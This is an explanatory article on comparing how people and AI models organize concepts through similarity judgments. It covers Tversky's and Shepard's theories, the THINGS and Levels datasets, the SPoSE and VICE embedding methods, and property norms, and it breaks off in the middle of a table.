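# Comparing the concepts of AI models and people through similarity judgments

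## What similarity judgments can reveal about concepts

A similarity judgment is a person's answer to a question about which things are alike. Psychologists collect many of these judgments to work out how people organize their concepts, such as placing a wolf near a dog and far from a teapot. AI models also treat some pictures and words as more alike than others, so researchers can give the same items to people and a model and compare how each organizes them. They call the degree of agreement representational alignment.

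Among photographs of a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart, the dog is the odd one out if the pictures are grouped by whether they show vehicles, and the canoe is if they are grouped by whether they show animals. Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2026) use this trio in *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* to show how much similarity judgments depend on context. A vision model with fixed similarities paired the canoe with the cart, which left the dog out. Born and colleagues inferred the human answer, the canoe, from an experiment in which a participant saw a picture of a deer among eight others and chose the two most like it. The participant preferred the dog and the horse cart to the canoe. This is only one person's choice, and nobody asked that person for an odd one out, but the deer plausibly drew attention to the animals in the other pictures.

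Two people can give different answers about how similar things are without either being wrong, so a single judgment reveals little about anyone's concepts. Thousands of judgments made under the same conditions reveal more, because they show which features people usually give weight to in those conditions.

### Representations, embeddings and concept spaces

A representation is the internal pattern, in a mind or a model, that stands for an object or a word. Psychologists cannot inspect a person's representations directly, so they infer them from behaviour. In a neural network, by contrast, each layer produces a list of numbers for a picture, and researchers can copy the list from any layer. This list, called an embedding, places the picture in a space with one dimension for each number, or 768 dimensions for the models that Born and colleagues used. A concept space is a geometric map of this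 kind, in which things that a person or a model treats as similar lie close together.

A common measure of closeness between two embeddings is cosine similarity. Multiply the two lists entry by entry, add up the products, and divide by the lengths of the two vectors:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The result is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. An invented example with only two dimensions shows the arithmetic. Let the first number stand for how much animal there is in a picture and the second for how much vehicle, and place the dog at (4, 0), the canoe at (0, 4) and the horse cart at (2, 3). The dog and the cart then have a similarity of 8 / (4 × √13), or 0.55. A similarity matrix is a table that gives this value for every pair in a set:

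| | Dog | Canoe | Horse cart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1 | 0 | 0.55 |
| Canoe | 0 | 1 | 0.83 |
| Horse cart | 0.55 | 0.83 | 1 |

Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022), in *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations*, use a table like this one to find a model's odd one out. They identify the most similar pair, here the canoe and the cart, and the remaining picture is the odd one out. The individual dimensions of a real model rarely have meanings as clear as "animal" and "vehicle", but the calculation is the same.

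Similarity matrices also let researchers compare a mind with a network, even though the two have no units in common. Each can yield a matrix over the same items, and the two matrices can be compared cell by cell. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023), a survey of the field, cites a 1970 paper by Shepard and Chipman for this approach, which is called second-order isomorphism. It requires the relations among the items to match, but the items themselves can be represented in different forms.

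Four kinds of model recur in comparisons with people:

- Image classifiers learn from photographs with category labels, and training pushes them towards the right label. Many have learned from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.
- Self-supervised vision models learn from pictures without labels. In many of them, training links two altered views of the same photograph, for example two different crops.
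- Image-text models such as CLIP learn from pictures paired with text. Training brings the embedding of a picture close to that of its own description and moves it away from those of other descriptions.
- Language models learn from text, largely by predicting the next word. Many current ones accept pictures too, and a researcher can simply ask them which things are alike.

Among the vision models that Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues tested, the training data and training objective had a large effect on agreement with people's similarity judgments, while size and architecture had almost none.

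### Shepard: similarity as distance

Treating similarity as closeness in a space is an old idea in psychology. *The analysis of proximities* (Shepard, 1962) described a computer program that can turn data on how often people confuse each pair of sounds into a map of the sounds. The program assumes only that the same rule connects confusions to distances for every pair, and that more confusion always means less distance. It does not require the distances or the rule itself as input. It searches for positions, in as few dimensions as possible, that place sounds closer together the more often people confuse them.

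The order of the distances alone is enough because ten objects make 45 pairs, and putting 45 distances in the right order leaves the points little room to move. The method is a form of multidimensional scaling, a family of techniques that psychologists still use to turn judgments into maps. Shepard also used distance in such a space to explain how far people generalize from one thing to another.

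### Tversky: features instead of distances

Distances obey three rules: every object is at distance zero from itself, the distance from a to b equals the distance from b to a, and a detour through a third point is never shorter than the direct route. In *Features of Similarity* (1977), the psychologist Amos Tversky argued that human similarity judgments fit these rules poorly.

The case against the detour rule (the triangle inequality) is the weakest. Jamaica is like Cuba because the two are near each other, Cuba was like Russia because of its politics, and Jamaica and Russia are not alike at all. Tversky conceded that such examples do not strictly refute the rule, since the rule concerns sums of distances and people's judgments may give only a ranking.

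The evidence on symmetry is better. Tversky found that 66 of 69 Israeli students preferred the phrase "North Korea is similar to Red China" to the reverse. To measure similarity judgments directly, he also had two groups of 77 students rate 21 pairs of countries on a 20-point scale. For example, one group rated how similar Poland was to the USSR, and the other rated how similar the USSR was to Poland. Ratings were higher on average when the less prominent country was the subject of the comparison.

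Context mattered as well. Tversky asked students which of three countries was most similar to Austria, and changed one of the options between groups:

| Options | Sweden | Hungary | Third country |
|---|---|---|---|
| With Poland as the third | 49% | 36% | 15% |
| With Norway as the third | 14% | 60% | 26% |

The country judged most similar to Austria changed even though Austria, Sweden and Hungary themselves were the same. The average shift across all 20 sets of countries was smaller, at 9 percentage points, but it is still hard to explain with a single fixed map.

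Tversky's alternative dispenses with points in a space. Each object is a set of features, and similarity is a contrast between the features that two objects share and those that only one of them has:

S(a, b) = θ f(A ∩ B) − α f(A − B) − β f(B − A)

A and B are the feature sets of the two objects, f measures how salient a set of features is, and θ, α and β are weights. The asymmetry follows if people attend more to the subject of a comparison than to its referent, so that α is larger than β. China's features are more salient than North Korea's. When China is the subject, the features it does not share with North Korea get the larger weight, α, so the similarity is lower.

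Context affects which things people judge to be similar. When students had to sort Austria, Sweden, Poland and Hungary into two pairs, most put Poland with Hungary. When Norway replaced Poland, nearly all of them put Austria with Hungary. Tversky proposed that features gain weight when they help to sort the set at hand.

The model also explains why judgments of similarity and difference are not exact opposites. In one group, 67% of students said that West and East Germany were more similar to each other than Ceylon and Nepal were. In another group, 70% said that the two Germanys were more *different* from each other than Ceylon and Nepal were. People knew many shared and many distinctive features of the Germanys, and a question about similarity draws attention to the shared ones.

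Tversky tested whether features can predict similarity by having 40 people list the characteristics of 12 vehicles, from buses to sleds. When he weighted each feature by how many people mentioned it, the lists predicted another group's similarity ratings with a correlation of 0.87.

Cosine similarity between embeddings is the same in both directions, so it cannot reproduce the North Korea effect. But Tversky accepted that symmetry is a useful approximation in many settings, and odd-one-out questions do not involve a direction. The dependence on context is a more serious problem for work with embeddings, because a model with one fixed embedding per picture will give the same answer for the dog, the canoe and the cart whatever the context.

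### Goodman: similar in what respect?

The philosopher Nelson Goodman argued in *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1972) that we say almost nothing when we call two things similar unless we specify how they are similar.

Counting the properties that two things share can't measure their similarity unless some properties matter more than others. If every class of things counts as a property, then in a world of n things, any two of them belong together to exactly 2ⁿ⁻² classes, so every pair shares the same number of properties. Which properties matter most depends on the occasion. At an airport check-in desk, a bystander may group the luggage by shape and colour, the pilot by weight and the passengers by owner. Similarly, if two glasses hold colourless liquid and a third holds red, the colourless two look most alike. But if one of those two holds hydrochloric acid and the red one holds water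 with a drop of dye, a thirsty person will group them differently.

Goodman argues that even when we specify how two things are similar, "is similar to" is "little more than a blank to be filled". To say that two things are similar in both being red is only to say that both are red.

The counting argument depends on treating every arbitrary class as a property, which few psychologists would accept. The point about occasions is harder to answer. Goodman did allow for some measurement, though. If many laboratory methods yield closely matching maps of, say, colours, then nearness on the map is a fair standard of similarity under laboratory conditions. But he denied that such a map records a similarity that exists independently of the procedure. It is reasonable to read any concept space the same way, as specific to a set of items and a task.

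### Nosofsky: one map, changing weights

The psychologist Robert Nosofsky offered a way to keep the map and admit the context. The positions of the items stay fixed, but attention stretches some dimensions and shrinks others. In a weighted distance,

d(a, b) = √( w₁(a₁ − b₁)² + w₂(a₂ − b₂)² + … )

the coordinates belong to the items and the weights w to the occasion. The invented numbers for the three pictures show what this can do. Double the animal dimension, as a deer in the middle of the screen might, and the dog moves to (8, 0) and the cart to (4, 3), while the canoe stays where it was. The cosine similarity of dog and cart rises from 0.55 to 0.80, that of canoe and cart falls from 0.83 to 0.60, and the canoe becomes the odd one out.

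With free weights, one could explain many answers after the fact, so the idea needs to be tested with a fixed map. Nosofsky did this in *Further tests of an exemplar-similarity approach to relating identification and categorization*. People first learned to identify 16 stimuli, and multidimensional scaling turned their confusions into a map. Nosofsky then used the same map, with attention weights, to predict how people would sort the stimuli in four separate categorization tasks. The predictions were accurate, but they depended on letting attention change the similarities from task to task. Nosofsky and Johansen also allow variation in how sharply similarity drops as distance grows.

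This is a good answer to Tversky's point about context. It also partly answers Goodman, because the weights specify the respects in which things are compared. It does not by itself explain asymmetry, because a weighted distance is still the same in both directions. The idea also applies to neural networks. Born and colleagues used a context picture to reweight the embeddings of six vision models, and the models' agreement with people's choices rose by roughly 7 to 10 percentage points over versions with fixed similarities.

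### Why compare a model with people

There are scientific and practical reasons to compare the concepts of AI models and people. A network can serve as a model of human vision or language only if it resembles the human system in more than its final answers. Developers also increasingly use AI models in place of human raters, and a model that groups things differently from people will give different ratings.

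Differences in concept space may also explain some of the failures of AI systems. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, point out that vision models often become much less accurate when new pictures differ from the training pictures, and that they are often confident when they are wrong. These models capture which breeds of dog are alike, but are much less systematic about broad relations, such as the one between dogs and fish, which look very different but are both animals. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues ask whether the missing broad structure contributes to the failures.

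Similarity judgments don't measure whether a model has good aims. Representational alignment is different from value alignment, which is the goal of building AI that accords with human values. A model could place poisons exactly where people do, near other poisons and far from food, but this wouldn't show whether it would help someone use one. Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues do raise the possibility that humanlike representations might make work on values easier.

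A score for agreement may be meant as evidence on any of three questions:

- Does the model rank similarities as people do?
- Does it do so for the same reasons?
- Will it generalize as they do?

A score bears most directly on the ranking, and even there only for the items and the task that produced it.

The reasons behind similarity judgments are harder to identify, because different features can lead to the same ranking. In ordinary photographs, an object's shape and surface texture tend to be correlated, so a model that relies on texture can agree with people who rely on shape. Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues compare this problem to sorting algorithms, because quicksort and bubblesort use different methods to produce the same sorted list. Disagreement is more informative here, because it means that the model and the person differ either in their representations or in how they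 get from representation to answer.

A model that generalizes as people do extends what it has learned to new cases the way people would, making the same mistakes. Such a model is not necessarily accurate, so separate evidence is needed to link similarity scores to human-like generalization and to accuracy. Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, observed that few studies had tested how representational alignment affects a model's later performance. Many had relied on the intuition that more alignment must be better, although some models with low alignment scores classified images more accurately.

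## Collecting human judgments and building a concept space from them

To compare people's concepts with a model's, researchers need many human similarity judgments and a way to turn them into a map of concepts. How they ask for the judgments affects how much effort the map takes to build and what it can show.

### Ways to ask which things are alike

The simplest design is the pairwise rating. A participant rates the similarity of two objects, for example from 0 ("not similar at all") to 10 ("very similar"), and the researchers average the ratings across participants. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues tested models against ratings of this kind. Ratings are easy to analyse because each average goes directly into a cell of the similarity matrix. But people use scales differently, so one person's 7 may mean the same as another person's 4. Partly for this reason, Muttenthaler, McClure and colleagues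 (2022), in *VICE*, prefer tasks in which people make a choice.

In the odd-one-out task, picking one of three items amounts to choosing the other two as the most similar pair, so each answer ranks one pair above two others. The third item also provides a context for comparing the other two. In *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior*, Zheng, Baker and colleagues (2019) give the example of a tomato and milk, which go together as food if the third item is a table. If the third item is wine, people may put the milk with the wine. Showing each pair with many different third items gives a measure of similarity that doesn't depend on any one of them.

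In the reference triplet task, participants judge which of two items is more like a third, the reference. The task suits questions about similarity in a particular respect. *Evaluating Steering Techniques using Human Similarity Judgments* (Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) used it with 46 roughly round objects (25 artifacts and 21 fruits and vegetables). Participants judged which of two objects was closer to the reference in size, or which was a more similar kind of thing.

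Muttenthaler, McClure and colleagues suspect that a reference item narrows people's judgments, because someone might simply pick the candidate with more of the reference's most prominent feature. The odd-one-out task has no reference, so people must compare all three pairs, and it is harder to find one feature that decides among them. This is a plausible argument for the odd-one-out task, but they offer it as speculation and did not test it.

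A fourth design has people arrange pictures on a screen, with similar ones close together. This is efficient, since one arrangement of 20 pictures gives 190 distances. But because the screen is flat, at most three pictures can all be equally far from one another. Researchers get around this by repeating the task with different subsets. In *Disentangling five dimensions of animacy in human brain and behaviour*, participants repeatedly arranged different numbers of pictures in a circular arena until their arrangements reached a set level of consistency.

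In 2021, Roads and Love used a fifth design to build ImageNet-HSJ, a large dataset of similarity judgments about photographs from ImageNet. The example with the deer used this design, with the deer as the query image. They also used active sampling, picking the trials whose answers would give them the most information.

An answer in this task ranks both chosen images above all six rejected ones, which makes 12 comparisons. Born and colleagues turned each trial into six odd-one-out questions by combining the two chosen images with one rejected image at a time. This assumes that if two images resemble the query, they also resemble each other, at least with the query in mind.

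| Design | What one answer gives |
|---|---|
| Pairwise rating | A number for one pair |
| Odd one out | One pair ranked above two others |
| Reference triplet | One pair ranked above one other |
| Arranging n items | Distances for all n(n − 1)/2 pairs, limited by the flat screen |
| Two of eight | Two pairs each ranked above six others |

### The cost of covering 1,854 objects

The largest dataset of odd-one-out judgments covers 1,854 objects. The number of pairs among them is

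1,854 × 1,853 / 2 = 1,717,731

and the number of triplets is

1,854 × 1,853 × 1,852 / 6 ≈ 1.06 billion.

Participants in this dataset earned $0.10 for 20 triplets and typically spent 2.8 seconds on each one. At those rates, collecting one answer to every triplet would cost about $5.3 million and take 96 years of continuous work.

Researchers have to sample triplets when there are 1,854 objects, but people can judge every triplet from a small set. In *Hierarchical organization of objects in scenes is reflected in mental representations*, participants judged all 14,190 triplets that 45 objects can form.

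Covering every pair once would take only 1.7 million ratings, but a single rating from one person is noisy, and people use rating scales differently. Each triplet carries information about three pairs, so a sample of 4.6 million triplets covers each pair about eight times, each time with a different third object.

### The THINGS judgments

In *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations*, Hebart, Contier and colleagues (2023) describe how they collected the judgments. The objects come from THINGS, a database of 26,107 photographs of 1,854 concepts. The concepts all have names in American English and include animals, tools, food, substances such as sand, and body parts such as legs.

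The judges were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. For each judgment, a worker saw three photographs side by side and clicked on the odd one out. A single unlabeled photograph represented each concept. Hebart and colleagues told the workers to focus on the objects but did not say what makes one the odd one out. Workers made these judgments in sets of 20 and could do as many sets as they liked.

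14,025 workers made 5,517,400 choices. Hebart and colleagues removed about 15% of these for signs of carelessness, which left 4,699,160 choices from 12,340 workers. The remaining choices covered about 0.4% of the possible triplets. They drew the triplets at random, but so that every pair of objects came up about equally often. Each pair appeared 7.99 times on average, and more than 98% of pairs appeared at least six times.

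The researchers set aside about 125,000 of the choices to measure consistency. For these, they showed the same triplets to many people, or twice to the same person. They used the rest to build and test the concept space.

Random sampling gives broad coverage but few difficult comparisons. If 5% of the objects were birds, only about one random triplet in 8,000 would consist of three birds. Most judgments are therefore about things as different as a suit, a flamingo and a car, and relatively few test how people tell similar things apart.

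### Levels: three grades of difficulty

Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues designed a dataset called Levels to cover fine distinctions as well as broad ones. It uses the odd-one-out task with photographs from ImageNet and three types of triplet:

| Type | Images | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|
| Coarse | Three different categories | 61.9% |
| Fine | One category | 65.9% |
| Class-boundary | Two from one category, one from another | 89.2% |

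The last column gives how often one participant's answer matched the majority answer of the other participants who saw the same triplet.

ImageNet contains many breeds of dog and species of bird, so random sampling would have shown participants these animals far too often. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues instead grouped ImageNet's classes into 717 broader ones, such as "dog", and sampled evenly from those. They recruited 508 people through Prolific, another website for paid studies, and kept the data of 473. Each person judged 330 triplets, with five people assigned to each one, so the data cover roughly 30,000 different triplets. The researchers told participants that they could base their choices on the images' meaning or appearance.

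The five answers per triplet let researchers measure disagreement directly, and the experiment also recorded response times. In *Evaluating and supervising vision models with multi-level similarity judgments*, an early report on the dataset, Born, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024) found that people answered class-boundary triplets fastest and most consistently. They suggest that people use their own strategies when no category boundary determines the answer, which would explain why three unrelated objects are about as hard to agree on as three dogs.

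### From answers to a map

Researchers can compute a similarity matrix directly from odd-one-out choices. *From photos to sketches* defines the similarity of two objects as the share of trials containing both in which participants picked the third object as the odd one out. This is a good measure with enough trials per pair, but with only eight, as in THINGS, it can take just nine values and depends heavily on which third objects happened to appear.

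Once researchers have a dissimilarity for every pair, they can map the items with multidimensional scaling, as Shepard did for sounds. The dissimilarities can also come from measures other than judgments, such as search times. In *Visual homogeneity computations in the brain enable solving property-based visual tasks*, 16 people searched for an odd object in arrays made from 32 objects. The researchers treated slow searches as a sign that two objects look alike, and used all 496 pairs to map the objects. *MM-MDS* used scaling to measure the similarity of examples within each of 240 categories, so that other researchers could choose pictures of known similarity.

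Ordinal embedding skips the matrix and fits the map to the choices themselves. Each answer in a reference triplet task says that item j is closer to item i than item k is, and the computer looks for positions that agree with as many answers as possible. People are not consistent, so the methods work with probabilities. In a version that Tamuz and colleagues proposed in 2011, the probability that a person picks j over k as more like i is

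P = (μ + D_ik) / (2μ + D_ij + D_ik)

where D is the squared distance between two items on the map and μ is a small constant. If j and k are equally far from i, the probability is one half. It rises as k moves away, and μ keeps it below 1 even when j sits exactly on top of i.

Ordinal embedding needs far fewer answers than there are triplets. To place n items in d dimensions, the number needed grows in proportion to

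d · n · log n

provided that researchers draw the triplets roughly at random. Studdiford and colleagues cite a 2016 proof by Jain and colleagues that about this many answers are enough to predict new comparisons, and that no method can do with substantially fewer. The formula gives a rate of growth, so the actual number also depends on a constant.

With 46 items and two dimensions, d · n · log₂ n is about 508. Studdiford and colleagues collected about five times as many answers, 2,500, for each method of steering their language models. That is still only about 5% of the 45,540 possible reference triplets. The error in predicting new answers shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of answers collected, so halving it takes about four times as many.

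For 1,854 objects in 66 dimensions, the same expression comes to about 1.3 million. The proof concerns a different task from the one in THINGS, so this figure is only a rough guide, but it helps explain why a few million judgments can replace a billion. The map has 1,854 × 66, or about 122,000, coordinates to estimate, and each judgment helps to estimate several of them.

### The choice rule for the odd one out

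Zheng and colleagues needed a rule for three options. They gave each object a list of numbers, none of them negative, and took the similarity of two objects to be their dot product, which is cosine similarity without the division by the lengths. The probability that a person picks object k as the odd one out then depends on how similar the other two are:

P(k is odd) = exp(S_ij) / [exp(S_ij) + exp(S_ik) + exp(S_jk)]

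S_ij is the similarity of i and j, and exp is the exponential function. This formula, called a softmax, turns any three similarities into probabilities that add up to 1 and gives the largest probability to the most similar pair.

Take the dog, the canoe and the horse cart again, with new invented coordinates for how much animal and how much vehicle each picture contains: (0.9, 0.2) for the dog, (0.1, 0.9) for the canoe and (0.6, 0.7) for the cart. The similarity of dog and cart is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.68. The other two follow in the same way:

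| Odd one out | Remaining pair | Dot product | Exponential | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | Canoe and cart | 0.69 | 1.99 | 37.8% |
| Canoe | Dog and cart | 0.68 | 1.97 | 37.4% |
| Cart | Dog and canoe | 0.27 | 1.31 | 24.8% |

People pick the dog as the odd one out only slightly more often than the canoe. Researchers would miss this if they recorded only the top choice.

The size of the coordinates matters as well as their proportions. Tripling every coordinate changes the probabilities to 51.6% for the dog, 47.2% for the canoe and 1.2% for the cart. Large coordinates therefore represent choices on which people nearly always agree. Cosine similarity would lose this information. Zheng and colleagues also tried using distances instead of dot products, but the predictions were slightly worse.

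In this rule, a third object provides context only by adding two competing pairs. It doesn't change how similar the first two objects are, so the rule can't reproduce the effect of the deer.

### SPoSE: dimensions with meanings

Zheng and colleagues called their method Sparse Positive Similarity Embedding, or SPoSE. It starts from random coordinates and adjusts them to make people's actual choices as probable as possible, while keeping most coordinates at or near zero. In the form that Muttenthaler, McClure and colleagues give, the computer looks for the table of coordinates X, with no negative entries, that minimizes

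− Σ log P(chosen pair in trial s) + λ Σ x_if

The first sum runs over all trials and is large when the model gives low probabilities to the pairs that people chose. In the worked example, it grows by 0.97 if the person picks the dog and by 1.39 if they pick the cart. The second sum adds up every coordinate of every object. The number λ sets how heavily large coordinates count. Zheng and colleagues held back a tenth of the judgments and chose the value of λ with which the model predicted them best.

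Both constraints help make the dimensions interpretable. Dot products stay the same if the whole space rotates, so without constraints the axes could point in any direction and would have no particular meaning. When no coordinate is negative, each one can represent how much of some property an object has, and sharing a property can only make two objects more alike. The penalty favours solutions where each object has only a few properties. In the first SPoSE space, the median object had 14 non-zero dimensions.

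The penalty also removes duplicate dimensions. Suppose two dimensions are identical, and an object has the value a on each. Together they add 2a to the penalty for that object. A single dimension with values 1.41 times as large produces the same dot products and adds only 1.41a, so the fitting process merges the two. Zheng and colleagues could therefore start with 90 dimensions, more than they expected to need, and discard the ones that shrank to almost nothing. With 1.45 million judgments, 49 dimensions remained.

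The computer isn't given the dimensions in advance, so researchers have to name them afterward. They sort the objects by their value on a dimension and look at those at the top. If these are all animals, the dimension is probably about animals. Muttenthaler, McClure and colleagues report that participants in an earlier study could label the 49 dimensions coherently. Some dimensions were categories, such as food, and others described functions, materials or looks, such as being a tool, being made of metal or having a coarse pattern. The names are interpretations, and the objects at the top of a dimension often share more than one property. In the 49-dimensional space, being green and being a plant formed one dimension, and they separated only when Hebart and colleagues added more data.

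Fitting the model from a different random start can give different dimensions, so Zheng and colleagues fitted it 12 times. Each run produced between 47 and 50 dimensions. On average, about 39 dimensions from one run had a counterpart in another run with a correlation of at least 0.8. Most dimensions are therefore reproducible, but around ten depend on the starting point.

Zheng and colleagues ran a harder test of whether the space can predict comparisons missing from its data. They chose 48 objects from different categories and collected judgments on all 17,296 possible triplets of them. They then refitted the model without any triplet that contained two or more of the 48, so it had to infer their similarities from how each compared with other objects. The predicted similarities correlated with the measured ones at 0.90. This is the best evidence that a small sample of triplets can recover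 the broad structure.

Researchers can also use the finished space to calculate similarities within a chosen context. The general similarity of two objects is the probability that people keep them together, averaged over every possible third object. To compare two animals as animals, researchers average only over third objects that are animals. Hebart and colleagues used this method to predict ratings from eight earlier datasets of objects within one category. The larger set of judgments improved the predictions for seven of them, though the average gain was only 0.04.

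### VICE: adding uncertainty

SPoSE gives each coordinate a single value without indicating how well the data support it, and it drops weak dimensions at a threshold that users have to choose. Variational Interpretable Concept Embeddings (VICE) keeps SPoSE's choice rule but gives each coordinate a mean and a standard deviation. Muttenthaler, McClure and colleagues fit these means and standard deviations by balancing how probable the coordinates make people's choices against how close the coordinates stay to a prior expectation of what they look like.

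Using SPoSE's penalty is equivalent to assuming that values become steadily rarer as they get larger, but most of the actual values were near zero and the rest were spread widely. VICE therefore uses a "spike-and-slab" prior, which mixes a narrow bell curve around zero with a wide one. This lets an object have almost none of a property or a lot of it, without pulling the large values towards zero.

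The standard deviations then determine which dimensions to keep. VICE counts the objects whose value on a dimension is above zero with at least 95% probability, and drops the dimension if there are five or fewer such objects. Fitting stops when the number of dimensions has stayed the same for 500 passes through the data.

With all the THINGS judgments then available, VICE predicted people's choices no better than SPoSE, at 63.8% against 63.7%. Its advantage was with less data. When Muttenthaler, McClure and colleagues used only 5% of the judgments, SPoSE did little better than guessing, while VICE did much better. VICE's dimensions also came back more reliably over 20 random starts:

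| Dataset | VICE | SPoSE |
|---|---|---|
| 1,854 objects | 87% | 81% |
| 2,372 adjectives | 77% | 72% |
| 36 foods | 87% | 63% |

The figures are the average share of dimensions that matched across runs with a correlation above 0.8. The difference for adjectives was not statistically significant. Most psychology experiments are closer in size to the one on foods than to THINGS, so VICE is likely to be most useful for experiments of that size.

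Muttenthaler, McClure and colleagues also derived a formula for how many judgments guarantee that errors on new triplets will be close to errors on the training data. For m objects and d dimensions, with their suggested settings, it is

n ≥ 50 · (m · d · ln 5 + ln 1,000)

For 1,854 objects and 49 dimensions, the formula gives about 7.3 million judgments. SPoSE got close to the best achievable accuracy with a fifth of that, so the formula is better read as a safe upper limit than as an estimate of what a study needs.

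### How many dimensions do people use?

It is tempting to read the number of dimensions as a fact about the human mind. Hebart and colleagues found that the number grew with the amount of data, and predicted from the first 1.46 million judgments that it would level off at around 67. With 4.7 million judgments they got 66, choosing the most reliable of 72 runs. This was an impressive prediction, but it was about what SPoSE would do with more data. Other methods give other numbers. *Similarity-based representation factorization for revealing interpretable dimensions in representational data* (2026) needed only 35 dimensions for the larger dataset and predicted choices almost as well:

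| Method | Judgments | Dimensions | Choices predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPoSE, Zheng and colleagues | 1.45 million | 49 | 63.7% |
| VICE | About 1.5 million | 44 on average | 63.8% |
| SPoSE, Hebart and colleagues | 4.7 million | 66 | 64.1% |
| Similarity-based factorization | 4.7 million | 35 | 64.0% |

The test sets differ somewhat, so small differences between rows with different numbers of judgments mean little. But 35 and 66 dimensions explain the same data about equally well, and the choice between them depends on how fine-grained one wants the dimensions to be. Researchers still use SPoSE for its readable dimensions. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026), for example, takes its map of human concepts from SPoSE.

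### What can go wrong

A concept space can only contain distinctions that the items bring out, so a narrow set of items limits it. Older studies were often small. *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Outperform Feature-Based But Not Categorical Models*, for example, used 92 images judged by 16 people. Studdiford and colleagues deliberately used 46 round objects, because holding shape constant makes it easier to separate size from kind, but a map of those objects can't show how people use shape.

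THINGS is much broader, though its selection of concepts follows American English vocabulary. The similarity task also uses only one photograph per concept. *Dynamic representation of multidimensional object properties in the human brain* notes that the resulting space may miss some visual variety within a concept. For example, a green apple and a red one would get the same coordinates.

Studying some properties requires a separate dataset. For *Core dimensions of human material perception*, researchers assembled 600 photographs of 200 materials and collected 1.8 million triplet judgments. They found 36 dimensions, many of which concern colour and texture.

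Careless participants make people look less certain than they are, because random clicks are spread evenly across the three options. If 90% of attentive participants choose the same option for a triplet and one participant in ten is guessing, the measured agreement falls to about 84%.

Hebart and colleagues excluded workers who answered too fast in at least five sets of 20 responses. A set was too fast if more than a quarter of its responses took under 0.8 seconds and more than half took under 1.1 seconds. They also excluded people who chose the same position on the screen suspiciously often or gave more than three different ages.

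These rules miss a person who guesses slowly and varies the position, but catch trials, which have an obvious answer, can detect such guessing. Levels used 16 triplets on which everyone in a pilot study had agreed, and excluded anyone who got fewer than 90% right. The study of foods used simpler trials, in which participants had to find a plus sign among other symbols. But if the answer is less obvious than researchers think, catch trials will also exclude people who merely see things differently.

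Since most people judge only a tiny share of the triplets, researchers combine everyone's answers into one space. Suppose 60% of answers to a triplet pick the dog and 40% pick the canoe. Everyone may waver between the two, or there may be two groups who each answer consistently. Zheng and colleagues' model does not distinguish these cases, and VICE also assumes that everyone shares one space.

In Hebart and colleagues' data, the most popular answer to a triplet got about 68% of the votes on average, but when the same person saw a triplet twice, their answers matched about 86% of the time. The true consistency is probably lower, because only 16 to 20 other triplets came in between and some people may have remembered their first answer. Even so, much of what looks like noise in the pooled data may be stable differences between people.

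The pooled space also reflects who took part. Muttenthaler, McClure and colleagues point out that their participants were Mechanical Turk workers in the United States, and that a chef might sort foods differently. A model's similarity judgments could differ from the pooled space and still match those of some participants.

A photograph of a tomato shows that it is red, while someone reading the word "tomato" may not think of its colour. Zheng and colleagues suggest that people might pair a tomato with a lipstick because both are red, which seems more likely when they can see the colour. However, a person who doesn't recognize an unlabelled object in a photograph can judge it only by its looks or by guessing what it is. Words can also stand for things that are hard to photograph, such as the qualities described by the 2,372 adjectives that Muttenthaler, McClure and colleagues analysed.

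The format of the stimuli matters most when researchers compare a language model with THINGS. If the model receives the names of the objects and people saw photographs, some of the disagreement may come from that difference rather than from how the model organizes its concepts.

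## Listing properties instead of judging similarity

When someone groups a tomato with a lipstick, researchers have to infer the reason. They can instead ask people to list or confirm the properties of each concept, such as "is red" or "has fur", and collect the answers in tables called property norms. Two concepts count as similar if they share many properties, so the table gives a concept space along with some of the reasons for the similarities.

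### Listing and verifying

The Leuven norms, which researchers in Belgium collected in Dutch, show both phases of the method. They cover 295 concepts, of which 129 are animals and 166 are artifacts. *Semantic Feature Verification in FLAN-T5* (Suresh, Mukherjee and Rogers, 2023) describes how 1,003 participants first listed ten properties for each of six to ten words. Four raters then judged whether each property was true of each concept, including concepts for which nobody had listed it.

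The second phase takes far more work. Mukherjee, Suresh and Rogers (2023), in *Human-Machine Cooperation for Semantic Feature Listing*, count 764 properties for the animals and 1,262 for the artifacts. That makes

129 × 764 + 166 × 1,262 = 308,048 pairs,

or more than 1.2 million answers from the four raters. Even so, the raters never judged pairs that cross the two groups, such as whether a pillow has fur.

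Two widely used English sets include only the listing phase. The McRae norms cover 541 concepts and come from about 725 participants. *The Centre for Speech, Language and the Brain (CSLB) concept property norms* (Devereux, Tyler and colleagues, 2013) covers 638 concepts, with lists from 123 people. In both sets, about 30 people described each concept.

People word the same property in different ways, so researchers have to clean the lists. For example, Devereux and colleagues merged "lives in the sea", "lives in the ocean" and "is marine". Otherwise two sea creatures could seem to have nothing in common just because people described them in different words. Researchers also drop properties that very few people mention. The McRae norms keep a property only if at least five people listed it for a concept, while the CSLB norms require only two. The CSLB norms contain 5,929 different properties,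 but a cutoff of five would leave only 2,725.

Devereux and colleagues compared the similarities from their norms with those from the McRae norms. Over 415 shared concepts, with the same cutoff, the rank correlation was 0.62. Two sets of human norms can therefore differ quite a lot in detail, so nobody should expect a model's lists to match either set perfectly.

Most norms in English use words as prompts. Antal and de Almeida (2026), in *Semantic properties and categorization norms for the 260 Snodgrass and Vanderwart objects*, used line drawings instead, and 100 people described each one. They point out that pictures can also cause problems. In an earlier set of norms, a photograph of an overflowing toy basket led people to list "has toys", which fits the photograph better than baskets in general.

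### From a table to similarities

Suppose that people list these properties for a tiger, a dog and a canoe, where 1 means that someone listed the property:

| | Has stripes | Barks | Has fur | Breathes | Needs a paddle |
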